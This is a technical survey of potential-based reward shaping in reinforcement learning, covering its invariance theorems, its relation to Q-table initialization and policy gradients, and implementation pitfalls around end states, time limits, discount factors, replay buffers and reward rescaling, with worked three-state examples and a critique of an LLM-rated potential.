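Knowing part of the environment's dynamics often doesn't give the designer more safe bonuses to choose from. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows only that certain transitions are impossible, such as moving diagonally in a grid. They prove that the potential-based form is still the only safe one if the possible transitions have what they call distinguishing actions: whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent could, for all the designer knows, have a separate action leading to each. The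 condition fails where the agent has no control. At the extreme, if each state has only one action, there is only one policy and any bonus is safe.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and potential-based bonuses are only some of them. However, checking whether an arbitrary bonus preserves them generally requires knowing which actions are optimal in that task, and a designer who knew that would have little use for a bonus. Potential-based bonuses are valuable because they require no such check.

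### What the bonus does in Q-learning

The bonus can help even if it shifts all returns equally. For Q-learning with a table, Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonus has exactly the same effect as starting the table at Φ.

The proof compares two learners that go through the same sequence of experiences. The first receives the bonus and starts with some table Q₀(s, a). The second receives no bonus and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). After each step, Q-learning moves one entry in proportion to an error, which is the reward plus γ times the best value in the next state, minus the current entry. In the three-state example with Q₀ = 0, the errors on the first trip to the goal are:

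| Step | Learner with the bonus | Learner that starts at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 + 0.22 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.22 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 1 − 0.80 + 0 − 0 = 0.20 | 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.20 |

The general argument is by induction. If the two tables differ by Φ(s) before a step, the bonus in one learner's error equals the amount that the potentials in the other's table add to its error. The errors are therefore equal, so both learners change the same entry by the same amount, and the tables still differ by Φ(s) afterwards.

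To behave identically, the learners must also choose actions based only on the differences between the action values in a state. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest value, taking it most of the time and a random action otherwise, and the Boltzmann rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. A policy that made probabilities proportional to the values themselves would not be advantage-based, because adding 10 to every value in a state would bring the probabilities closer together.

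Wiewiora's result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that update each estimate using the next one. It doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, where changing the value of one state also changes the values of others.

The potential is thus a first guess about values, which experience gradually overwrites. Wiewiora concluded that anyone who stores values in a table should initialize it with Φ and leave the rewards alone. With continuous states there is no such table, but a bonus lets the designer use any function of the state as Φ, even one the agent's own representation could not express.

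The equivalence also shows how a bad potential can slow learning. Q-learning can take exponentially long to find a goal if its starting values are too low, but optimistic starting values keep the time polynomial in deterministic environments. A potential-based bonus can cause or avoid the same delay.

### What the bonus does in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs whole episodes and changes the policy's parameters in the direction

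expected value of the sum over t of [ ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · G_t ]

Here G_t is the return from step t onwards, and ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely. The update increases an action's probability more when a higher return follows it.

A potential-based bonus turns G_t into G_t − Φ(s_t), by the same telescoping as before. Subtracting Φ(s_t) doesn't change the expected direction of the policy update, because Φ(s_t) depends on the state but not on the action. The average of ∇log π(a | s) over the policy's actions in s equals the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying every term of the average by Φ(s) still gives zero.

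Practitioners subtract numbers of this kind, called baselines, to reduce the random variation of the estimate. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the identity for language models trained to imitate demonstrations. The log-probability that the imitating model gives each word fragment equals an underlying reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. With γ = 1 and full returns, training on the log-probability as a reward gives the same expected gradient as training on the underlying reward.

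The choice of Φ can still affect the variance of the gradient estimate. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies potential-based bonuses to chip design, notes that a potential correlated with the return reduces this variance, while one unrelated to the return increases it.

Because of this equivalence, a potential-based bonus can fail to help when rewards are sparse. If a task gives no reward before the goal and the current policy never gets there, the expected gradient of the task return is zero. With full returns and a potential of zero at the end of the episode, adding the bonus leaves that gradient at zero. The agent may drift because of noise, but on average the bonus doesn't push it towards the goal.

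Most policy-gradient agents in use don't wait for the full return. An actor-critic agent trains a second network, the critic, to estimate each state's value V(s), and judges an action largely by the error r + γV(s′) − V(s) over one or a few steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has learned V − Φ under the shaped reward, the potentials cancel and this error is the same as without the bonus. The cancellation is exact only if the terminal potentials are zero, the agent handles time limits correctly and nothing rescales the rewards.

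The bonus therefore affects training while the critic has not yet learned this shift. If the critic outputs roughly zero everywhere at the start of training, the error contains the full bonus, so steps towards higher potentials look good before the agent has ever reached the goal. Something similar happens in Q-learning, where the bonus replaces an uninformed starting guess. But the critic must also learn V − Φ from the agent's observations, which may be difficult if Φ depends on a map that the agent lacks.

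### Potentials that depend on the action

Sometimes the designer's knowledge is about actions, for instance that a robot in a certain corridor should turn left. A potential over states can express this only indirectly, through the states the actions lead to. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action. In one of their two methods, look-ahead advice, the bonus is

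F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state. The other method, look-back advice, compares the current pair with the previous one.

The look-ahead sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The value of each action shifts by its own potential:

shaped value of (s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

The ranking of actions within a state can therefore change in the wrong direction. In the three-state example, the optimal values in s₀ are 0.90 for "forward" and 0.71 for "back". Suppose the designer correctly advises going forward by setting Φ(s₀, forward) to 0.5 and all other potentials to 0. The shaped values of the optimal policy are then 0.40 for "forward" and 0.71 for "back", so the advice would make an agent that picks the action with the higher value go back.

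Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the remedy is to add the potential back when choosing an action. The agent takes the action with the highest shaped value plus Φ(s, a), which gives 0.90 and 0.71 again. Wiewiora's view of the potential as a starting guess makes this correction plausible. A learner that started its table at Φ(s, a) would act on the whole entry, including the advice, whereas the table of a learner with the bonus lacks the advice.

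Behboudian and colleagues also examined an earlier method that left out the correction, which Anna Harutyunyan, a co-author of their 2020 paper, had proposed with other colleagues. The method learns an action-dependent potential from arbitrary advice during training. The earlier team argued that if the potential starts at zero, there is nothing to add back. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the experiments with good advice, such as rewarding moves to the right or down in a grid with the goal at the bottom right, and also found faster learning. But they proved that starting at zero is not enough and showed that advice could make the agent settle on a worse policy. The earlier team had missed this because its experiments did not test whether advice could change the final policy. When Behboudian and colleagues added the missing correction, advice no longer changed the optimal policy, but good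 advice no longer sped up learning. They then turned to letting advice influence the choice of actions directly and fade out.

In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) had already applied potential-based advice to policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, whose policies can be stochastic by design. They proved that the state-based form also preserves optimal stochastic policies.

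### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem concerns the policies that are best once learning is complete. It does not imply that the agent will reach one of them sooner, or at all within the available training time. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) acknowledges that, under its own version of the theorem, a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by drawing exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Parr takes some comfort in the damage being limited, since the optimal policy survives, but this is little help to a designer who has to stop training after a fixed number of steps and use whatever policy the agent has by then.

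*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) warned that the approximations and exploration rules of practical algorithms can keep an agent from reaching the optimum in a reasonable time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how far results in practice can depart from the theorem. They used PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, to train agents to cross a small grid through a single opening, either in a wall or in a strip of lava that ends the episode if touched. The agent saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it. Each condition had ten runs of three million steps.

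One comparison isolates the form of the bonus. Both versions used the straight-line distance to the goal, but one was potential-based and the other paid for progress without charging for retreat. These are the average final success rates with the 7 × 7 view:

| Bonus | Wall | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Potential-based | 97% | 61% |
| Progress only | 0% | 0% |

On the wall task, which every agent learned without a bonus, all 20 agents with the progress-only bonus failed and ended up moving in loops in almost every episode. The potential-based form prevented this failure, but with this potential it brought no detectable improvement over no bonus.

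Other runs failed despite the theorem. With a potential based on the shortest path around the wall and a 5 × 5 view, three of ten agents never learned the wall task, while all ten agents without a bonus learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive bonus their negative potentials added at every step. But after they shifted the potential to reverse the bonus's sign, two of ten agents still failed, and they leave the cause open. Three failures in ten runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that policy invariance doesn't guarantee successful training.

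The theorem doesn't make training safe either. During the first 500,000 steps on the lava task with the 7 × 7 view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without a bonus and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. Entering any terminal state, including lava, cancelled the negative potential and so gave a positive bonus, which misled agents that had not yet learned the value of reaching the goal. These failures only wasted time in the simulator, but similar failures on a physical robot might be crashes.

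Finally, the theorem takes R as given, so a potential-based bonus preserves any mistakes in R. It also preserves ties, where two policies earn the same task return but the designer prefers one of them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of cells next to lava, but this made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of the early episodes still ended in lava. The agent regained on leaving such a cell what it had lost on entering, even if it left by stepping into the lava. A designer who wants the finished agent to keep its distance from lava has to include that preference in R.

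## Getting end states, timing and stored data right

Potential-based bonuses are safe only if the potentials cancel over the episode, and training code can break this cancellation without producing any error message.

Summing the discounted bonuses over each finished episode catches most of the mistakes. The bonus at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the learner's discount factor and t starts at 0. The total should be −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. An ordinary log of undiscounted bonuses can't be used for this test, because when γ is below 1 its total varies with the agent's route even if the code is correct.

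### End states

The potential must be zero in every state where an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived this rule from the telescoping sum of discounted bonuses, γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both.

This term can do a lot of damage in the three-state task. If Φ is −20 in all three states, including the end state, every step earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2.

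| Policy | Task return | Φ = −20 everywhere | Φ = −20, but 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.90 | 4.70 | 20.90 |
| Cycle between s₀ and s₁ | −0.47 | 19.53 | 19.53 |
| Stay in s₀ | −1.00 | 19.00 | 19.00 |

With a potential of −20 in every state, including the end state, finishing is worth 2 + 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 4.7. Staying in s₀ earns 1.9 per step forever, a discounted total of 19, so the best policy no longer finishes. Setting the end state's potential to zero changes only the bonus for the last step, from 2 to 20. Finishing is then worth 2 + 0.9 × (1 + 20) = 20.9, which is 1.9 more than staying, the same difference as under the task reward alone.

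During training, the shaped return rises and episodes lengthen until they reach the step limit. With a potential of +20 everywhere, each step would instead reduce the reward by 2, and an agent might rush to the nearest end state, even if it counts as a failure.

The same mistake can happen without anyone defining a potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). Adding 2 to every reward at γ = 0.9 therefore gives the −20 example. The shift is harmless in a task that never ends, but it can change the best policy in a task with end states, which earlier work on such shifts had overlooked.

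A designer may still want to shift the potential, for instance to suit the learner's starting estimates. The shift must then exclude the end states. This preserves the best policy but adds a large one-off bonus or penalty on the last step, such as the 20 in the −20 example. Müller and Kudenko warn that this bonus or penalty can draw exploration towards poor end states, like the lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, or push it away from all end states.

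Grześ's example has two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse end state has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last bonus to zero instead of the last potential. This only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the last state before the end is left over. In the three-state task with a potential of −20 in every state, finishing would be worth 2.9 and staying would still be worth 19.

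The one exception to the rule is that all end states can share the same non-zero potential if γ is 1 and every policy eventually finishes, because every episode then has the same amount left over. With γ below 1, a non-zero potential causes trouble even when there is only one end state, as the table shows.

A neural network used as the potential won't necessarily output zero at the end of an episode. Bahrpeyma therefore advises explicitly setting the potential to zero there, which takes one extra condition in the code.

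### Time limits

Most training runs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that whether this cut-off counts as an end depends on what the limit is for.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a match of fixed length. Nothing after the cut-off matters, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one of their examples, the agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 at first and −1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent can't learn this policy without knowing how much time is left.

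In other cases, the designer resets the environment after a time limit only to give the agent more varied experience, and wants behaviour that would continue indefinitely. The learner should then bootstrap, which means using its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards it will never see. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated hopping robot trained this way on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps. When the limit was part of the task and the robot could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just before time ran out.

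When an episode stops, the code should count both the last state's potential in the bonus and the learner's estimate of that state's value, or neither. Grześ, and Müller and Kudenko, give a stricter rule, which sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at step limits. That rule is correct for a learner that also counts the future after the cut-off as zero, as Grześ assumes, but wrong for one that bootstraps. Under the shaped reward, the value of the next state is V(s′) − Φ(s′), so the bootstrapping learner's estimate already includes the subtraction that cancels γΦ(s′) in the bonus.

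The three-state task with potentials of −20 and a zero at the end shows the size of the error. The agent chooses "back" in s₀ just as time runs out. The table gives the value an otherwise accurate learner would assign to this choice, after removing the constant shift of 20.

| | Potential of the last state kept at −20 | Potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner counts the last state's value | 0.71 | 18.71 |
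| Learner counts it as 0 | −18.10 | −0.10 |

The correct figure is 0.71 if the task really continues and −0.10 if it really stops. The other two figures are wrong by 18, which is 0.9 × 20. In the upper right cell, "back" looks far better than "forward", which is worth 0.90, so the agent learns to stall until the time limit. In the lower left cell, the agent is penalised for whatever it was doing when time ran out.

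Even when the episode truly ends at the time limit and the potential there is correctly zero, the agent needs to observe the current time step. Otherwise, "back" in s₀ usually earns a bonus of 2 but earns 20 on the last step, and the agent can't observe what causes the difference.

The code therefore has to record why each episode stopped. In the standard robot benchmarks that Pardo and colleagues used, learners treated a time-out like any other ending by default. The test on the bonus total must also change for episodes cut off for convenience, because their correct total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

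### One discount factor for bonus and learner

The γ in the bonus must be the same number as the γ in the learner's update, a condition that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state explicitly. The two can easily drift apart, because programmers often compute the bonus in the environment's code and set the discount factor in the learner's configuration. If the bonus uses another value, γ_b, it becomes

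γ_b Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_b − γ)Φ(s′)

Leaving γ out is the same as setting γ_b = 1, so the last term is again an extra reward or penalty at every step, proportional to the potential.

Suppose someone raises the learner's γ in the three-state task from 0.9 to 0.95 but leaves the bonus's γ at 0.9. With potentials of −20 before the end state and 0 at it, every step that does not end the episode earns 1 too much. Staying in s₀ is then worth 38, more than the 21.95 for finishing. If both used 0.95, finishing would be worth 20.95 and staying 18.

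Over an endless episode with a constant potential, this mismatch adds up to (γ_b − γ)Φ/(1 − γ). Even a small mismatch therefore has a large effect when the potential is large or the discount factor is close to 1. People typically notice it when they tune γ and the agent's behaviour changes disproportionately. The simplest protection is to have both parts of the program read the discount factor from the same setting.

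### Potentials that change during training

Many designs update the potential while the agent learns, for example by retraining the network that produces it. Some researchers believed that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is unnecessary if the bonus takes the form

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is therefore the one used when it arrived, even if the potential has changed since. The sum still telescopes, and the bonus return is −Φ(s₀, t₀).

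If code recomputes the potential of both states at every step, an update between two steps causes an error: the code adds a state's old potential on arrival and subtracts its new one on departure. The fix is to store the potential used on arrival until the agent leaves the state.

To show that the potential never has to converge, Devlin and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gave 100. In one condition, every state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the upper limit of the random potential rose with distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away. Across 100 repetitions of each condition, the agents learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without a bonus.

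A changing potential can slow learning because it makes old and new estimates hard to compare. In the three-state task, "forward" in s₀ is worth 0.90 and "back" 0.71. Suppose the learner estimates "back" while Φ(s₀) is 0.5 and stores 0.71 − 0.5 = 0.21 in its table. Φ(s₀) then rises to 1.5, and the learner estimates "forward" at 0.90 − 1.5 = −0.60. The agent will prefer "back" until it has tried it often enough to bring that entry below −0.60, toward its new value of −0.79. For the same reason, a changing bonus, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to a different starting table.

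The proof does not cover these temporary errors because it concerns the policies' returns, not how the learner estimates them. Bahrpeyma sees a further difficulty when the potential comes from the learner's own value estimates. The reward then depends on the function it helps to train, and the theorem does not show that this loop is stable when a neural network produces the estimates.

### Replay buffers and multi-step returns

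Off-policy learners keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. By the time the learner reuses a transition, the potential may have changed several times. The code can then keep the stored bonus or recompute it in one of two ways.

It is wrong to refresh only the potential of the state the agent arrived in. This could happen if the buffer stores the task reward minus the old Φ(s) as one number and the code later adds γ times the current Φ(s′). If the potentials of s₀ and s₁ have both risen by 1 since the agent collected the data, every transition that does not end the episode gains 0.9. Staying in s₀ forever then gains 9 in total and finishing gains only 0.9, so the original lead of 1.9 for finishing becomes a lead of 6.2 for staying. A potential that grows during training would reward the agent for prolonging the episode.

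Recomputing both potentials with the current version does not break the sum. Every stored transition then gets the bonus that a single fixed potential would have given it, so the best policies stay the same. But their values change at the next update, so all the learner's value estimates are wrong by the change in potential, and the critic's error jumps. Bahrpeyma describes the result as a sequence of different static problems.

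Leaving the stored bonuses unchanged preserves their sum over the original episode. But a training batch mixes transitions from many stages of training, so two records of the same step may have different bonuses only because the agent took that step at different times.

Bahrpeyma found no controlled comparison of these options. Recomputing both ends is probably the better default, because it at least makes all the stored data consistent. The buffer must then store the task reward separately from the bonus, along with whatever the program needs to evaluate both potentials. Holding the potential fixed for long stretches also helps, as does refreshing the target network (a delayed copy of the critic that many algorithms use to compute their training targets) when the potential changes. Without the refresh, the targets will combine new bonuses with old values.

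Published descriptions do not always make the choice clear. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) recomputes stored bonuses after each update of a learned potential, but Bahrpeyma could not tell from the description whether this covers both ends of a transition.

Some learners add up the rewards of n steps before they use a value estimate. With one version of the potential, the bonuses in this window reduce to γⁿΦ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t), and the value estimate cancels the first term. If the transitions up to s_{t+k} use an old version and the later ones use a new version, the window contains a leftover γ^k(Φ_old(s_{t+k}) − Φ_new(s_{t+k})), even though each transition is consistent by itself. The code should either recompute the whole window with one version or, when leaving each state, subtract the same potential value it used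 on arrival. The same applies to λ-returns, which average over windows of different lengths.

On-policy learners such as PPO avoid the storage problem because they train only on fresh data. If the potential changes only between batches, each window also uses a single version of it. The learners' critics still have to adjust after every change.

### Normalising and clipping rewards

Training software often rescales rewards before passing them to the agent. Dividing every shaped reward by the same positive number is harmless, but many programs divide by a running estimate of the spread, which changes as data comes in. A state's potential may then be divided by one number when it is added on entry and by another when it is subtracted on exit, so the two terms don't cancel. If the divisor rises from 4 to 5 while the agent is in a state with a potential of −20, the remainder is −20 × (1/4 − 1/5)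 = −1, before discounting. By then, a goal reward of 1 would be scaled down to 0.2.

Programs that also subtract the average reward shift every reward by a constant, which Müller and Kudenko warned about. If the average is −2, the program adds 2 to each reward and recreates the −20 example, including the non-zero potential at the end.

Clipping causes a similar failure. If the potentials are −20 with a zero at the end, and the software clips every shaped reward to between −1 and 1, the reward of 21 for the last step becomes 1, and so does the reward of 1.9 for staying in s₀. The discounted return is then 1.9 for finishing and 10 for staying, even though the potential meets every requirement.

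Checks for these errors should use the reward the learner receives, after all rescaling. With the task reward temporarily set to zero, the discounted total of each finished episode should again be the same for every route from a given start. A designer can safely rescale the bonus by multiplying the potential by a fixed number before training. Bahrpeyma recommends logging the task reward and the bonus separately, and perhaps normalising them separately. If each has its own running divisor, however, the bonus's weight relative to the task reward will keep changing during training.

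### Checking a claim about language-model scores

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* computes the potential from a language model's ratings. One prompt has the model turn the task into a list of subgoals. Another has it rate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. The potential is this rating times a positive constant c. A separate check detects when the subgoal is complete and moves the agent on to the next one. The paper claims that the ratings can be "arbitrarily wrong at any individual state" without changing the best policies.

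The proof first assumes that the episode never ends and drops the term γ^T Φ(s_T) because it shrinks to zero as T grows. After two steps at γ = 0.9, however, γ^T is still 0.81. The paper's numerical check on the three-state task includes this term. It gives the best shaped return for each of four potentials, and for a potential of 1 everywhere the return is 0.71. This equals 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, so the end state kept its potential of 1. With an end potential of zero, the return would have been 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

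Another row, for a deliberately bad potential, gives −5.05. If the end potential were zero, the start potential would have to be 5.95, but the paper describes potentials of 10 to 20 times the reward. A start potential of 10 and an end potential of 5 would give exactly −5.05.

Finishing remained the best policy in all four rows, but this is weak evidence for the claim. Finishing leads the next-best policy by 1.37, and its return includes 0.81 times the end potential, so the best policy changes only if the end potential is below about −1.7. The proposition covers any bounded function, including a potential of −20 everywhere, which would have produced a counterexample.

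The proposed scorer could not produce −20, because its ratings are never negative. But positive potentials at end states can also mislead the agent. Suppose the agent is one step from both the goal and a dead end. The goal gives a reward of 1 but the model rates it 0, while the dead end gives no reward but the model rates it 1. Both moves subtract the current state's potential, and before that subtraction the goal gives 1 and the dead end gives γc. With γ = 0.9, the dead end scores higher when c exceeds about 1.11. The published algorithm does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, and adding that step would remove this problem.

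The algorithm also mishandles the moment when the subgoal changes. It computes the bonus with the old subgoal g at both ends of the step, as γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), and only afterwards checks whether g is complete. If so, the next step subtracts the potential for the new subgoal g′. The two terms for s′ no longer cancel, and what remains is

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

A subgoal that the agent has just completed should have a rating near 1, and the next one will often start near 0. The leftover is then close to γc and acts as a flat bonus for each completed subgoal. The planning prompt allows at most 12 subgoals, so a single plan has at most 11 changes of subgoal and a total leftover of less than 11c. But the system also requests new plans at regular intervals and when the agent is stuck. Each change of plan can add another leftover, positive or negative, so the total over a long episode has no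 such limit.

To fix this, the program should check for completion first and then use the new subgoal for the state the agent has reached:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The sum then telescopes over pairs of state and subgoal. The program should store each rating until the agent leaves the state, since a language model may rate the same description differently a second time. Even random ratings cancel if the program reuses the stored number, as the random potentials did in the maze.

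This correction would need only one new rating per step. The paper estimates about two calls to the language model per step, which would have made training take weeks on the available hardware. The paper's only training experiment therefore ran without the bonus (c = 0), so it provides no evidence about how the bonus affects learning.

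## Choosing or learning the potential

A potential-based bonus leaves the best policies unchanged whatever the potential, so the choice of potential only affects how fast the agent learns. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested the optimal value function V\* as the ideal. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, showed why it works so well. With Φ = V\*, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

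expected value of [ R + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s) ] = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

With V\* as the potential, the shaped reward is zero if the action is optimal and negative otherwise. In the three-state task, V\* is 0.9 in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 0 at the end. "Forward" therefore has a shaped reward of 0 in both states, while "back" has −0.19 in s₀ and −0.29 in s₁. The agent can recognise a mistake after one step.

The designer doesn't know V\* in advance, and wouldn't need to train an agent if they did. They have to find a rough substitute and work out how much it can help.

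### Shortening the wait for feedback

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) measures a task's difficulty by its reward horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must look to find the best action. A task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold in every state the optimal policy can visit. First, the best plan for the next H steps must begin with the action that is best in the long run. Second, returns must not vary so much that the agent needs a huge number of trials to tell the best plan from the alternatives. With V\* as the potential, the first condition holds at H = 1. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, the horizon may be as long as the episode.

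One analysis covers a simple algorithm that tries every plan for the next H steps, fixes the best first action, and moves on to the next state. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2^H plans, which is 32 for a horizon of 5 and 32,768 for a horizon of 15. The learning time grows exponentially with the horizon, but it depends on how many states a good policy visits rather than how many the environment has. A potential that shortens the horizon by a few steps can therefore greatly reduce training time, and it needs to be accurate only in and around the states a good policy visits.

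Laud and DeJong also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, whose episodes lasted about 30 actions. They took a bonus that had worked well before and delivered its average value after every action, every 5 actions or every 15.

| Bonus delivered | Episodes until the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
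| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Learning slowed as the delay grew. However, the walker received only one average per interval, so longer intervals also reduced the total bonus. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the smaller total bonus.

### How much a rough value estimate can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, calculated how much an approximate value function can reduce the experience an agent needs. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, episodes of H steps (H is now the episode length), and rewards between 0 and 1 that the learner knows in advance. The learner also receives a guess Ṽ at the optimal values, and a number β ≥ 1 such that

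V\*(s) ≤ β · Ṽ(s) for every state s

They modified UCBVI, an algorithm that gives each action an exploration bonus of order 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried it. The bonuses make UCBVI's value estimates deliberately optimistic, and it plans with those estimates. Their version uses the guess, Ṽ, to change the bonus and the value estimates instead of adding it to the reward as a difference of potentials. It multiplies the exploration bonus by a quantity based on Ṽ, so the agent explores unpromising states less, and it caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s).

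The cap lets the agent skip whole regions. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a corridor and the goal on the left is worth 5. If the cap on the first state to the right is 3, then after a few tries the estimate for turning right falls below 5, while the optimistic estimate for turning left stays at 5 or more. The agent then stops turning right, so it never has to explore the states beyond.

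The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total task return the agent loses over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the leading term is

H · β · Ṽ_max · √(S_remain · A · T)

Here Ṽ_max is the largest value of the guess, A is the number of actions, and S_remain is the number of states that the guess cannot rule out. A second term grows only with the logarithm of T. Without the guess, the comparable bound has H² in place of H · β · Ṽ_max and the total number of states in place of S_remain. The guess therefore improves the bound most when it rules out many states and the optimal values are small compared with the episode length.

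Gupta and colleagues tested this in small mazes, making each guess by multiplying the true values by random factors. The guess helped much more in a corridor where half the space was useless than in one where all exploration led towards the goal. The cap usually contributed more than the scaled exploration bonus. Guesses with β of 1.2 and 1.5 performed about equally well, but very inaccurate guesses slowed learning.

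These results don't carry over directly to potential-based bonuses. In the method analyzed, the agent can permanently abandon the best route if a guess along it is too low, even after multiplication by β. A potential with the same error would leave the best policy unchanged. But the analysis does suggest that a potential should make useless regions look clearly worse than the best route.

### Offset and scale

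The theorem still holds if the potential is shifted or multiplied by a constant, as long as end states stay at zero. But these changes can greatly affect training, even when the potential is V\*. Müller and Kudenko showed this in 2025 on a 25 × 25 grid. With V\* as the potential, a Q-learning agent found a good route quickly if its Q-table started at zero. If the table started at 1 or −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

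The reason lies in the first update of each entry. If every entry starts at Q_init, the update raises the entry only when

shaped reward > (1 − γ) · Q_init

With V\* as the potential, even the best action has a shaped reward of 0. If the table starts at 1, each action therefore looks worse once the agent has tried it, and the agent keeps switching to others. If the table starts at −1, many poor actions look better after one try, so the agent repeats whichever it tried first. The best start is slightly below zero, where good actions rise and bad ones fall. (The paper prints 0.01 for this start, but its explanation requires a negative number, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

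As Wiewiora proved, a fixed potential has the same effect as different starting values in the table. A designer can therefore correct a poor start by shifting the potential, which is useful with neural networks, whose initial outputs are hard to set. For a shift of b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward on every ordinary step, Müller and Kudenko derive the value

b = (1 − γ) · Q_init − r

where r is the task reward on an ordinary step. After this shift, the first update raises an entry exactly when the original bonus was positive.

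Tests of the rule used DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed. The network's initial outputs were near zero, so the rule gives b ≈ 1. Of the values tested, only 0 and 1 led to reliable solutions, and 1 gave the best policies. In cart-pole, where each step has a reward of +1, learning was faster with every b of zero or less than it was without the bonus, and every positive b led to almost complete failure.

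The potential of end states stays at zero, so the shift also changes the reward for the last step, by about 100 when b = 1 and γ = 0.99. On a grid with a reward of −1 per step and a similar shift, some agents learned very quickly, while others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

The scale of the potential also matters. If the goal reward is 1, all other rewards are 0 and the table starts at zero, potentials should stay between 0 and 1. With a potential of 3 next to the goal, the final step would give a shaped reward of 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent would be penalized the first time it reached the goal.

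Small improvements cause a further difficulty. With a positive potential, a step that raises it by δ still earns a negative bonus if

δ < Φ(s) · (1 − γ)/γ

At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.5, the bonus is negative for any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.005. This penalty discourages useful steps until the agent has learned what follows them. Müller and Kudenko propose an exponential of the original potential. With a base of 32 and the right offset, a gain of about 0.003 in the original potential is enough to avoid the penalty at every level.

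In an earlier robotics experiment, the potential-based form was useful mainly because its scale needed less tuning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. It added three reward terms, for an upright body, a target height and well-aligned leg joints, either directly or as differences of potentials. In ten runs of each version, the potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally. But training was much less sensitive to their weights than to those of the direct terms.

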